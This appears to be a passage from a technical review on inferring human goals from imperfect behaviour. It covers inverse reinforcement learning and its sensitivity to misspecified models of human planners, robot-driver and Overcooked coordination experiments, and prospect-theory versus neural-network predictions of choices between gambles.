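All the pairs of goal and planner that fit a person's behaviour give the same forecasts as long as neither the goal nor the planner changes. If only one changes, the forecasts can differ. Suppose the person choosing between A and B gets more time to think, and the forecaster expects this to raise β by 1. If she is the pursuer, her β goes from 1 to 2 and she picks A 94% of the time. If she is the avoider, her β goes from −1 to 0 and she picks A half the time. If she chose from habit, she may still pick A 80% of the time.

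This is a case of model shift. A black-box model has no basis for predicting the change without recordings of people who had more time. A structured model can predict it, but only if it has correctly separated the goal from the mistakes. A few choices made after the change would show which forecast was right, and the forecaster could then go back to predicting from recorded behaviour.

Helping the person is harder. An assistant that orders on her behalf must choose between A and B, and even a complete record of her behaviour is consistent with either choice. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an existing theorem to show that, with no assumption about the planner, whatever the assistant does, there is some possible goal under which its loss is at least half the largest loss it could ever cause.

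In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) make the same distinction between uses of the method. The inferred reward must match a person's real intentions if the aim is to learn what she wants, but if the aim is to imitate her, it only has to help the imitation.

### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

One response is to learn the planner from data as well. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids in search of rewards, with some risk of slipping sideways at each step. Five of the simulated people had a systematic bias:

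- A naive procrastinator overvalued immediate rewards and stopped at a small reward on the way to a large one.
- A sophisticated procrastinator foresaw the temptation and took a longer, riskier route to avoid it.
- A myopic planner looked only a few steps ahead.
- An overconfident planner underestimated the chance of slipping.
- An underconfident planner overestimated it.

An optimal planner and a noisy copy of each of the six brought the total to twelve.

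The learned planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate planning by passing values between neighbouring squares. It takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs a probability for each action. Training can adjust the network alone, the rewards alone, or both together.

Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar grids. This does not rule out the noisy avoider, so they added one of two assumptions. In one version, they gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. It learned the planner from those and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal. They first trained it on simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit the biased agents. This second version treats rationality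 as a soft prior.

For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann planner and kept it fixed while inferring rewards. They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much of the true reward the plan collected. They also measured how often each method predicted the person's next action after the walls moved. The accuracy figures below are simple averages over the twelve simulated people.

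| Method | Share of the maximum reward | Accuracy at predicting actions |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 67.0% | 58.8% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 79.7% | 59.4% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Learned planner, starts from optimal | 86.4% | 61.2% |
| Learned planner, no rationality assumption | 2.6% | 69.1% |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 71.9% | 24.1% |

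Learning the planner recovered better rewards, on average, than either fixed assumption. Assuming optimality failed worst with noisy demonstrators, collecting only 8.5% of the reward with the Boltzmann demonstrator, because under that assumption every mistake must be interpreted as intentional.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the benefit was small compared with the reward lost by using a neural network to plan. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner collected 98.1% of the reward and the learned planners collected between 86% and 89%. The results support this conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner collected more than the learned ones for all six of these, even though five were biased, probably because most of them still ended up at the best square. With the noisy Boltzmann demonstrator, the exact planner collected 8.7%, which is why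 its average is so low.

The fifth row shows the learner with no assumption of rationality. It inferred nearly worthless rewards but predicted actions in these grids better than every other method. Its reward score was the same 2.6% for every demonstrator, as if the network had fitted the behaviour entirely through the planner and learned nothing about the goal. That is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores goals.

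The accuracy column can understate how well a method inferred the goal. Several actions are often equally good in these grids, so a method can infer the goal correctly and still fail to predict which action the person takes. The exact planner often recovered the goal almost perfectly but scored near the 20% expected from guessing among five actions. The test also used thousands of demonstrations in simple simulated worlds, which favours the method with the fewest assumptions.

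### How wrong the assumed planner can be

Any planner a modeller writes down will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how sensitive the inferred goal is to errors in the planner. Two groups have analysed this mathematically and reached rather different conclusions.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. Still, if the person really is Boltzmann-rational and the observer assumes the wrong β, the inferred reward has the right ranking, because a wrong β only scales all the values by the same factor. This result assumes unlimited data, which the forecaster in the merging example did not have.

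An error in the discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts, can be far more harmful. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed rate differs at all from the true one, the distance can reach 0.5, at which the two rewards are nearly unrelated. For example, suppose the observer assumes that a reward one step later is worth 0.94 as much, and that entering a house adds 940 to a person's reward while leaving it one step later subtracts 1,000. For someone with that discount rate, these cancel out (940 − 0.94 × 1,000 = 0), so they never affect her behaviour, and the observer cannot tell whether they belong to her reward function.

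If her true rate is 0.95, the deal is worth 940 − 950 = −10 on every visit. An observer who happened to include the deal would conclude that she wants to avoid the house. Making the deal a hundred times larger raises the loss to 1,000, so a large enough deal can outweigh her real goals no matter how small the error in the rate is. The paper proves a similar result for small errors about how actions lead to outcomes.

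Another of their theorems covers small errors in the observed behaviour itself, and it applies to the Boltzmann model among others. Someone who picks A 51% of the time appears to prefer A, but if an error lowers that figure to 49%, she appears to prefer B. Their measure leaves out the strength of preferences, so this change counts as a complete reversal, though a forecaster would hardly notice it.

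Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, obtained both a negative and a positive result. The negative result is that when actions are continuous, the inferred reward can be very wrong even if the person's planner is arbitrarily close to the assumed one. In their construction, a person follows the assumed model almost exactly, but is vastly more likely to choose the precise actions in the dataset if her goal is of a certain kind. The range of affected actions can be so narrow that her overall behaviour barely changes. The recorded actions are then overwhelming evidence about her goal, but an observer using the assumed model misses it. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the person's bias has to coincide with the data.

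For the positive result they assume that a single reward fits the data best and that the probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that once a rising parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. The average squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c} \times D$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour, averaged over the situations she visits, and $c$ measures how strongly the probabilities curve as the reward changes. With $c = 0.1$ and $D = 0.01$, the squared error is at most 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

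Hong and colleagues also bound $D$ itself for particular biases. For a wrong discount rate, the bound is proportional to the error in the rate. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, but the constant is large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.91, the formula gives a bound of about 11 on $D$, whereas a model that guesses uniformly among five actions has a divergence of only 1.6 from a person who always picks the same one. The bound guarantees that a perfect model gives no error, but at realistic discount rates it is too loose to be informative about a nearly perfect one.

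The remaining disagreement comes mostly from which goals the observer considers. Skalse and Abate let the reward take any value for every possible move, which allows deals like the one with the house. Hong and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming a unique best reward, but Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two reward functions can have similar parameters and still rank behaviours in opposite orders. They accept that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still contains the true reward. The driver model in the merging example is restricted in this way because it has only a handful of weights.

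Hong and colleagues restricted the reward even further in their experiments, to one unknown number. In grid worlds it was the value of reaching a goal square, and in the game Lunar Lander it was the position of the landing pad. They simulated people who underestimated randomness, undervalued the future, misjudged the lander's thrust or were still learning to fly it. In every case, small errors in the planner led to small errors in the estimate of that number.

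Hong and colleagues also collected flights from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a behaviour-cloning model on these flights, treated it as the true human, and moved the assumed planner step by step from near-optimal towards that model. The error in the inferred position shrank as the planner got closer to the model. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one path between two planners, and an observer at the end of that path would already have a black-box model of how people fly.

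### People who forget and people who are still learning

More recent work models specific causes of mistakes rather than mistakes in general. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who act sensibly on memories that have decayed. In its test, a simulated person sees an object in one room of a T-shaped maze and must remember it in order to walk to the arm that matches it. As her memory of the object fades or changes, so does her belief about which arm is correct, and she may turn the wrong way even though she plans well.

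The observer keeps many guesses about how fast her memory decays and, for each, many guesses about what she currently remembers. After every step it gives more weight to the guesses under which her action was likely. In simulations this recovered the true memory limit from fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could use the result to decide whether she needed a hint or direct instructions.

Zhu and colleagues' method works because the observer already knows the maze, the task and the form that forgetting takes, and has to learn only how strong the forgetting is. Shah and colleagues' learner with known rewards had a similar advantage, since knowing the goal let it identify mistakes. These simulations don't address whether decaying memory explains the errors of real people.

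Someone who is still learning poses a different difficulty, because her early choices reflect ignorance more than preference. A new subscriber to a film service may try westerns and comedies before finding that she likes thrillers best. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices alone. They assume only that she has "no regret", meaning that the average amount she loses, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero over time.

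This is enough to find her best option. The observer names whatever she chose last time. After the first choice, its shortfall each time equals hers on the previous choice, so its total exceeds hers by at most 1. If her total shortfall over 10,000 choices is 100, the observer's is at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice.

The same assumption is not enough to recover how much she values everything else. Once she has settled on thrillers, her choices may never show whether she prefers comedies to westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of inferring her full reward function, there is a no-regret learner for whom the method's total error grows in proportion to time. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with estimates that converge on the truth, she keeps choosing lesser options occasionally, and they prove that an observer can estimate the rewards from how often she chooses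 each option. It remains a conjecture that the observer can also guarantee accurate choice probabilities by their measure.

The rule for finding her best option is to copy her last choice, as a very simple black-box predictor would, without modelling her goals. The observer needs her values for comedies and westerns only when thrillers are unavailable, and a no-regret learner's choices may provide no evidence about that case.

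### How much has to be assumed

The impossibility results apply to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, or only that simpler explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann say this is no reason for despair, and hope that a few minimal assumptions will let an observer infer the rest from enough data. People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that let them tell aims from mistakes.

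Such assumptions can be quite weak. Assuming that people get what they want more often than by chance is enough to rule out the noisy avoider. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, starting from an optimal planner raised the average reward from 2.6% to 86.4% of the maximum, even though most of the simulated people were not optimal. The observer may not need to know the exact size of a bias either. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality badly harmed reward inference, but that assuming the right type of bias often gave much better results, even with the wrong parameters.

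A person with a known bias can reveal more about her goals than a perfectly rational person would. In one example, a rational person moves away from a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so an observer can't learn about those rewards from her path. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows she is optimistic can tell where it is.

The evidence that weak assumptions suffice is much better for inferring goals than for predicting actions. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the optimal start improved the inferred rewards but lowered accuracy at predicting actions from 69% to 61%. Assuming that people are nearly competent can also mislead when a whole group makes the same mistake. An observer who watched the Lunar Lander players crash short of the pad and assumed they were good pilots would tend to infer that the pad was closer to the crash sites than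 it was. The observer could detect this error by watching flights towards a pad whose position was already known.

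## Tests in which a robot or game partner relies on the prediction

The experiments in simulated grid worlds scored a model on the goal it inferred or on how often it predicted the person's next action. If a robot acts on the prediction, the experimenter can also measure how well the robot does. These measures sometimes rank models differently, because a less accurate prediction can lead to a better action. Suppose a robot car gains 1 point by moving in if the driver yields and loses 4 if she doesn't, so that moving in is worthwhile only if she yields more than 80% of the time. If she actually yields 85% of the time, the robot should move in. A model that predicts 99% leads it to do so, despite a squared error of 0.0196. A model that predicts 78% has a quarter of that error but makes the robot wait.

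### A robot car and a simulated driver

Swamy and colleagues wrote up their driving study twice, in January 2019 and in May 2020. In both versions, the robot car looks for the manoeuvre that earns it the most reward, given how it predicts the other driver will react. The other driver is a program that assigns weights to the features described earlier and picks the best manoeuvre by those weights. The structured model assumes the driver works this way, so in the basic test it only has to learn the weights.

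The 2020 version uses the merge from the start of this report. In the 2019 version, the robot starts behind the driver and tries to pass her. Its reward puts ten times as much weight on progress as hers does, and its best manoeuvre is to drift slightly out of the lane and press her into making room. To find that manoeuvre, it has to predict how she will respond.

The structured model learned from off-policy data, meaning recordings of the driver reacting to cars other than the robot. The 2020 version compared it with black-box models trained on three kinds of data:

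- recordings of the driver's other interactions
- her reactions to the robot's own driving
- her reactions to a robot that already drove optimally

Data collected while the robot drives optimally around a person is idealised, because driving that way requires already knowing how the person reacts. Only the black-box model trained on this idealised data matched the structured model, and it needed about ten times as much data.

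The 2019 results suggest why the kind of data matters so much. A robot using a black box trained on off-policy recordings never learned to pass the driver, probably because its own manoeuvres caused covariate shift. Another black box, refitted repeatedly on the robot's own driving, almost matched the structured model but needed about a hundred times as much data. Swamy and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the robot's planning, which compares many manoeuvres before choosing one. The robot therefore needs good predictions for manoeuvres it has never carried out, but its own driving provides data only on the ones it chose.

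They also tested a model-free learner, which makes no prediction about the driver. It used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that tries out ways of driving and shifts towards those that earn more reward. In the 2019 version, it needed several orders of magnitude more data than the black-box models and still earned less reward. Part of this disadvantage is unrelated to predicting people, because the other methods start out knowing how cars move. Practising alone on the road first did not help much once the driver appeared.

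### Drivers who break the assumption

Swamy and colleagues then altered the driver to imitate things a designer might get wrong about people. The 2019 version has seven altered drivers and the 2020 version has eight. The table compares the 2019 results for the structured model and the black box refitted on the robot's own driving.

| How the driver differs from the assumption | Which model earned the robot more |
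|---|---|
| She cannot see cars in her blind spots | Structured |
| She swerves away if the robot angles towards her lane | Structured |
| She dislikes having a car in her blind spot | Structured |
| She can only turn and accelerate half as hard | Structured, though both earned less than before |
| Her discomfort near a car depends on direction as well as distance | Black box, after 900 samples |
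| She plans one step ahead instead of five | Black box, after 500 samples |
| She drives slowly and stops dead if a car is less than two lengths behind | Black box, by a wide margin |

The blind-spot alterations made the model's assumption wrong but did little harm, because the robot approached from directly behind and was almost never in a blind spot. For the last three drivers, the error affected the manoeuvre itself. With the driver who plans one step ahead, the robot using the structured model settled on changing lanes completely after about 250 samples, and more data did not improve the result. The black-box model eventually learned that the robot could stay closer and push her aside.

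In the 2020 version, a robot using the structured model could earn more reward than one using a black box, even when the structured model predicted an altered driver wrongly. Swamy and colleagues explain that the model's errors offset the robot's short planning horizon. Suppose merging loses the robot 6 points of reward at once and then gains it 1 per step. A robot that predicts this correctly but plans only five steps ahead expects a net loss of 1 and stays put, although merging would gain it 19 over 25 steps. If its model wrongly predicts that the driver will make room and the initial loss will be only 4, the robot expects a gain of 1 and merges. The error helps because the robot plans too few steps ahead, so with a better planner the same error could reduce its reward.

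The two versions differ on whether the black box eventually wins. The 2019 version concludes that it does, given enough interaction data. This was clearest for the last three drivers in the table; with the original driver, the black box only came close. In the 2020 version, neither kind of data that a robot could realistically collect was enough for the black box to catch up. The authors' expectation that black boxes would eventually win held only with the idealised data. The change of manoeuvre may partly explain the difference.

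In a transfer test in the 2019 version, Swamy and colleagues trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones without retraining. The robot earned more reward with the structured model for every altered driver, including those with whom a retrained black box would have done far better. They attribute this to the structured model's resilience to covariate shift, but the test also involved model shift, because the driver's responses had changed as well as the situations. A robot meeting a new person can therefore do better with a wrong theory of her behaviour than with a black box, until it has spent enough time with her.

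Swamy and colleagues warn that their alterations may not resemble how real drivers depart from the theory, and that they tested only one task and one version of the theory. They also acknowledge that assuming the driver knows the robot's plan is a very strong assumption. They say the study doesn't settle which model to use, and expect the amounts of data to differ in other tasks.

### A cooking game for two

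Overcooked is a video game in which players run a kitchen together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version that researchers have since used widely to test cooperation between people and machines. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns them 20 points. Some of the five kitchens are so cramped that the chefs easily collide, and in another, neither chef can make and serve a soup alone.

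Assuming that the other player is rational is riskier with a partner than with an opponent. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that assumes perfect play expects 3 points and gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points but gets 1, the worst possible outcome, if its partner makes a mistake.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen to model real players. They split the games in half and trained a behaviour-cloned player on each half. A reinforcement-learning agent trained with one clone as its partner. The other clone, called the proxy human, stood in for a person in the tests.

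The clones were weak partners in unfamiliar situations. They sometimes repeated an action forever, such as walking into each other, so the researchers made them act randomly after three steps in the same position. In two of the five kitchens, a pair of clones scored well below the average human pair. The clones had learned only from games between people. An agent in training takes the game into other situations, where the clone's errors can compound and reinforcement learning tends to exploit them. Carroll and colleagues suggested giving the human model a theory of mind or repeatedly collecting new games between people and the latest agent.

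Even so, training with a model cloned from human play worked better than training with other machines. Agents trained with copies of themselves, or with a small population of other agents, scored very well together but badly with the proxy human. In one kitchen, they ignored one of the two pots and waited for soup from the other while their partner filled the one they ignored.

The researchers then paired each of 60 people with one of three agents. The agent trained with a clone did better than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. These results exclude 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over the agent trained with copies of itself fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

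The clone predicted these people's actions much less accurately than it predicted the proxy human's, yet it made the agent a better partner. One reason is that people adapted by learning which routes an agent kept taking and staying out of its way, which no clone could do.

A fairly good prediction can be useless to a planning agent. The planning agent played well when it had the exact model of the proxy human, but when it relied on the other clone, trained on the other half of the same games, it often got stuck in a loop until the game ended and earned few or no points. The researchers had made every player's choices deterministic to keep the planning manageable, so nothing broke the loop. The reinforcement-learning agent had trained with a clone that acted somewhat randomly, and it coped with the mismatch.

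Given that contrast, the clone may have helped because it was unpredictable and exposed the agent to more situations, rather than because it resembled people. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely, because training with a population of agents should have had the same benefit and didn't. But *BCR-DRL* (2024), which proposes a different way of training cooperative agents, reports gains even with a simplified random model that behaved very differently from real players. A cooperative agent's score is therefore weak evidence that its model of people is accurate.

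### Partners with a theory of mind

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) tried the theory-of-mind remedy in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. Their artificial partner lists the remaining tasks, chooses one, and then chooses movements to carry it out. Its parameters control how far ahead it plans, whether it infers what the other chef is doing, how often it pauses, and how random its movements are under a Boltzmann rule. Because it plans, it should behave sensibly in kitchens and situations that nobody has recorded.

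They trained agents with clones, with these planning partners, or with a mixture of both, and measured each agent's average reward with 20 test partners, half of them clones and half planning partners. They also measured the share of hand-written tests each agent passed. Each test puts the agent in an unusual situation where the right action is obvious, such as finding a finished soup on a counter or having a partner who has stopped playing.

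When the planning partner was itself tested, with its parameters set for maximum ability, it scored 86% on the tests with unusual states, 95% on those with unusual partners, and 75% on those that required memory, although it has almost no memory. None of the trained agents scored above 65%.

Agents learned little of this ability by training with a planning partner. Those trained with a single planning partner did handle unusual states better than those trained with a single clone, but the difference disappeared when Knott and colleagues started the training games from situations that had occurred between real players. The planning partner had apparently helped by widening the range of states the agent saw, which recordings of human play could also do.

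Training the agent with a population of clones instead of a single clone improved both its test scores and its average reward. Using several planning partners instead of one usually made no difference or lowered both. Knott and colleagues suspect that the planning partners differed so much that the agent could not learn to cooperate with all of them. An agent trained with a mix of clones and planning partners was about as robust as one trained with a population of clones and earned clearly more reward, probably because the test partners were the same kind of mixture.

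The two measures also gave conflicting results for some methods. Starting from recorded situations raised the robustness scores but lowered the average reward of agents trained with planning partners. An agent can therefore get better at rare situations and worse at common ones, and average reward alone would not show this. Knott and colleagues call their conclusions about particular training methods preliminary. They did not use human partners in the final tests because results from initial games with people were too noisy to be informative without a huge sample.

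### Mistakes that people repeat

A person who takes a longer route to work today will probably take it again tomorrow. The usual Boltzmann model misses this because it treats each departure from the best action as an independent random error. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the best of her three options. If the forecaster already knows that she only wants to get to work, the Boltzmann model has nothing to update, and it still predicts B on the fifth day.

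Their alternative applies the Boltzmann rule to whole policies instead of single actions or journeys. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of every action in every situation, and its own probability grows exponentially with the total reward $J(\pi)$ that it is expected to earn:

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

Bayes' rule then updates these probabilities after every action. In a simplified case with two routes, B is worth 1 more than A each day, and the commuter's policy is either a habit of taking A 90% of the time or a habit of taking B 90% of the time. With β = 1 and reward measured per day, the B habit starts out about 2.2 times as likely as the A habit.

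| Days on which she has taken A | P(A tomorrow), usual Boltzmann model | P(A tomorrow), distribution over policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.90 |

A forecaster who didn't know the commuter's goal could explain the same record by deciding that she likes route A. Under the new model, she can instead have a bad habit while her goal stays the same. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) relaxes the usual model differently, by letting β vary between situations, so a person can be careless in some and careful in others. But as long as β stays positive, the best action is still the most likely in each situation, so the model would still predict route B.

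Overcooked has far too many possible policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore trained a network that takes in the state of the kitchen and 1,000 random numbers, with each set of random numbers producing a different policy. They rewarded the network for producing policies that scored well and differed from each other. They then simulated 50,000 players and trained a second network on those games to predict a player's next action from what the player had done so far. This method required a simulator of the kitchen and knowledge of what the players wanted, but no games between people.

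The usual Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing at predicting recorded human games from three of the original kitchens. The new model came close to a behaviour-cloned model in log-likelihood, although it learned about each player only during a single game of about three minutes. The clone had trained beforehand on other people's games in the same kitchen.

The Boltzmann model's failure was somewhat less severe than "no better than random" suggests. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, and a model can score well by predicting "stay" often. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those actions out, the Boltzmann model did better, though still worse than the other two. The new model's advantage also depends on assuming that people are consistent. It initially gives more weight to policies that nearly always take the same action in the same situation, and it predicted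 people less well when the researchers reduced that extra weight.

Agents trained with partners drawn from the new model, which predicted better, scored higher than agents trained with the usual Boltzmann model and came close to the score of an agent trained with a clone. The test partner was a cloned proxy human, not a person. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) also uses cloned proxies but adds games with real players. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) also aims for human models that support collaboration with less data.

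In two of the additional experiments, prediction accuracy did not match how well the agents collaborated. The new model can recognise a player's habits because it remembers their earlier actions, yet agents with memory played about as well as agents without it. Laidlaw and Dragan think this may be because such agents are hard to train. Cutting the random numbers from 1,000 to 100 made the agents worse partners, although the second network predicted people as accurately as before.

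The new model keeps the rationality assumption as a soft prior, which a few minutes of someone's behaviour can override. It still expects people to be close to optimal, and Laidlaw and Dragan say it may do badly with anyone whose behaviour is very far from optimal.

### Learning from one to three demonstrations

The rationality assumption should be most useful when there is almost no data. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) tested a robot arm that sees a person perform a household task one to three times and must then do it with new objects in a new arrangement. Copying the person's movements would not work because the objects are in different places, so the robot has to infer what the person was trying to achieve.

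A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, generates short computer programs from the demonstrations to describe possible intentions. One program might specify that the utensils go in the pot upright, in order of size. A planner then estimates how likely the demonstrations would be if the person had each intention and acted roughly rationally. The estimate uses two Boltzmann rules, one for how the person chooses an overall plan and one for how she carries it out. Plans with many easy ways to succeed count as better than plans that need one lucky movement.

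The planner also compares what she did with what she could have done instead. If she takes a detour when a direct route was available, she probably had a reason. If she keeps a mug upright all the way to a coaster when most easy ways of moving it would have tilted it, she probably meant to keep it upright. The vision-language model uses the scores to revise its proposals, and the cycle repeats.

Zandonati and colleagues compared this with a version in which the vision-language model revised its own programs without scores from the planner. The table gives the share of new arrangements in which each version completed the task in a simple two-dimensional simulation.

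| Type of task | Demonstrations | With rationality scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Spatial, with rules such as "if there is a triangle" | 3 | 24% | 14% |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 percentage points, so the improvement is clear for the spatial tasks but uncertain for the tasks with added rules. Extra demonstrations helped much more when the system could judge which explanations made the person's behaviour sensible.

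The physical robot was tested on only four tasks. With the rationality scores, the system inferred the correct intention in three of them, whether it saw one demonstration or three, but it inferred none correctly without the scores. Excluding errors by the physical arm, the success rate in new scenes rose from 42% with one demonstration to 57% with three, compared with 10% for three demonstrations without the scores. The number of correct intentions stayed the same because each program was scored only as right or wrong, which left out small refinements. Some correct programs failed because the planner could not handle a cluttered scene, and the arm sometimes dropped things.

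These results support the rationality assumption under favourable conditions. The robot already had a planner, a detailed reconstruction of the scene and a vision-language model that could estimate well what people usually want. The demonstrators were deliberately showing how to do a task, so they had reason to act more purposefully than a commuter following a habit. The tests also did not include a behaviour-cloned robot trained on the same demonstrations. They measured how much the rationality scores improved one system and whether the robot could finish the job, but not how well it could have predicted the demonstrator's movements.

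## Contests between theories and neural networks on large choice datasets

Choices between gambles test a model of people more directly than a robot's performance at merging or cooking, which also depends on the robot's planner. The experimenter knows every payoff and probability the person saw, no other player affects the outcome, and researchers can score the prediction itself. Theorists have also studied such choices for almost 300 years, so researchers can compare black-box models with well-developed theories.

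### Three theories of one gamble

Suppose a woman with €100 is offered a gamble that is equally likely to win her €20 or lose her €15. Under the oldest theory, she maximises expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. The gamble's expected value is 0.5 × €20 − 0.5 × €15 = €2.50, so she takes it.

Expected utility theory keeps the probabilities but replaces each amount of money with its utility, how much it matters to her. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, each extra euro matters slightly less than the one before. The gamble is then worth as much to her as a sure gain of about €1, so she still takes it, though she has less to gain.

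Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, changes the treatment of both money and probabilities. It counts gains and losses from where the person stands now, instead of total wealth, and losses weigh more than gains. It also assumes that people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Nagata (2025), in *On the Comparative Performance of Machine Learning and Economic Models*, fitted a simple version to the answers of 2,939 students. Its value function is

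$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \lambda x & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

and its weighting function, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed, is

$$w(p) = e^{-b(-\ln p)^{a}}$$

The fitted value of λ was 1.96, so losing €1 hurt about as much as gaining €2 pleased. The weighting parameters were $a = 0.60$ and $b = 0.90$ for gains, and $a = 0.64$ and $b = 0.94$ for losses. With $a = b = 1$, the weighting function would leave probabilities unchanged. Other versions of the theory also curve the value function, so the tenth euro counts for less than the first.

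For the gamble above, a probability of one half gets a weight of 0.486 on the gain and 0.475 on the loss. The gamble's value is 0.486 × 20 − 0.475 × 1.96 × 15, or about −4.3, so she refuses. The theory can also predict that people will take bets that look unattractive, because a 1-in-8 chance gets a weight of 0.25, twice its true size. The table shows the sure amount equal in value to the gamble under each theory.

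| | Even chance of +€20 or −€15, instead of nothing | 1-in-8 chance of €20, instead of €4 for sure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | +€2.50, takes it | €2.50, refuses it |
| Expected utility | +€1.00, takes it | €2.31, refuses it |
| Cumulative prospect theory | −€2.18, refuses it | €4.95, takes it |

The first version of prospect theory, from 1979, weighted each probability separately. With the weights above, it would value a gamble with eight equally likely prizes between €19 and €20 at nearly €40, more than the gamble could ever pay. The word "cumulative" refers to the correction made in the 1992 version, which ranks the outcomes and distributes the weight among them, so that the weights add up to one in a gamble with only gains.

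To predict choices, researchers usually put these values into the Boltzmann rule. All three theories therefore assume that people maximise something, with some noise, though prospect theory no longer requires that it be something sensible.

### The Choices13k dataset

Black-box models did poorly in early contests because the datasets were tiny. Influential papers relied on a few dozen choice problems, and the largest dataset at the time had fewer than 300. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) analysed 9,831 problems covering a much wider range of payoffs and probabilities. Their public release, the *choices13k Dataset*, has choice rates for 13,006 problems.

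Participants chose between two gambles at a time, and the researchers paid them for one choice selected at random. The models predicted the share of people who chose each gamble. Peterson and colleagues fitted each model to about 9,000 problems, tested it on about 1,000 others, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

### Dropping one assumption at a time

Peterson and colleagues built a series of neural networks whose architectures enforced progressively weaker theories. The most constrained, neural expected utility, could learn any utility curve but had to multiply each utility by its stated probability and add the results. Neural prospect theory could also learn a curve for the probabilities. A "value-based" network could combine payoffs and probabilities by any formula but had to value each gamble independently of the other. The least constrained network, called context-dependent, took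 in both gambles at once and had no theoretical constraints.

Most of these classes contain the more constrained ones as special cases. If a less constrained network predicts new problems better, the assumption removed from it had reduced accuracy. The table gives the share of problems in which each model correctly predicted which gamble the majority preferred.

| Model | What it assumes | Correct majority |
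|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | Subjective payoffs, true probabilities | 81.41% |
| Neural prospect theory | Subjective payoffs and probabilities | 82.33% |
| Context-dependent network | Nothing about how people decide | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | Two versions of each curve, chosen to suit the problem | 84.15% |

The model with no theory predicted about 330 more of the 9,831 problems correctly than the model with the most restrictive theory, a gain of 3.4 percentage points. The models differed more clearly in squared error on the choice shares, the paper's main measure. That error fell at every step from the most restrictive theory to none, and it fell most when the network could process both gambles together.

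The models' ranking depended on how much data they had. With a few hundred problems, theories by human researchers tended to beat the networks. The learned utility curve outperformed every hand-made one after about a quarter of the data, or more than 2,000 problems, and the learned curves of neural prospect theory overtook the hand-made ones after about a fifth. Cumulative prospect theory beat the simpler version of prospect theory on small samples but fell slightly behind it on large ones. BEAST, a psychological model that combines expected value with several kinds of mental simulation, beat the context-dependent network on small samples but lost to it as the data grew. Researchers later built BEAST into a hybrid called BEAST-GB.

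These crossover points, measured on real choices, are the ones the bias-variance calculation predicts. They also suggest why psychologists' theories are simple. Peterson and colleagues point out that experiments with a few hundred problems may have kept them that way, because more complicated theories would have predicted choices less accurately.

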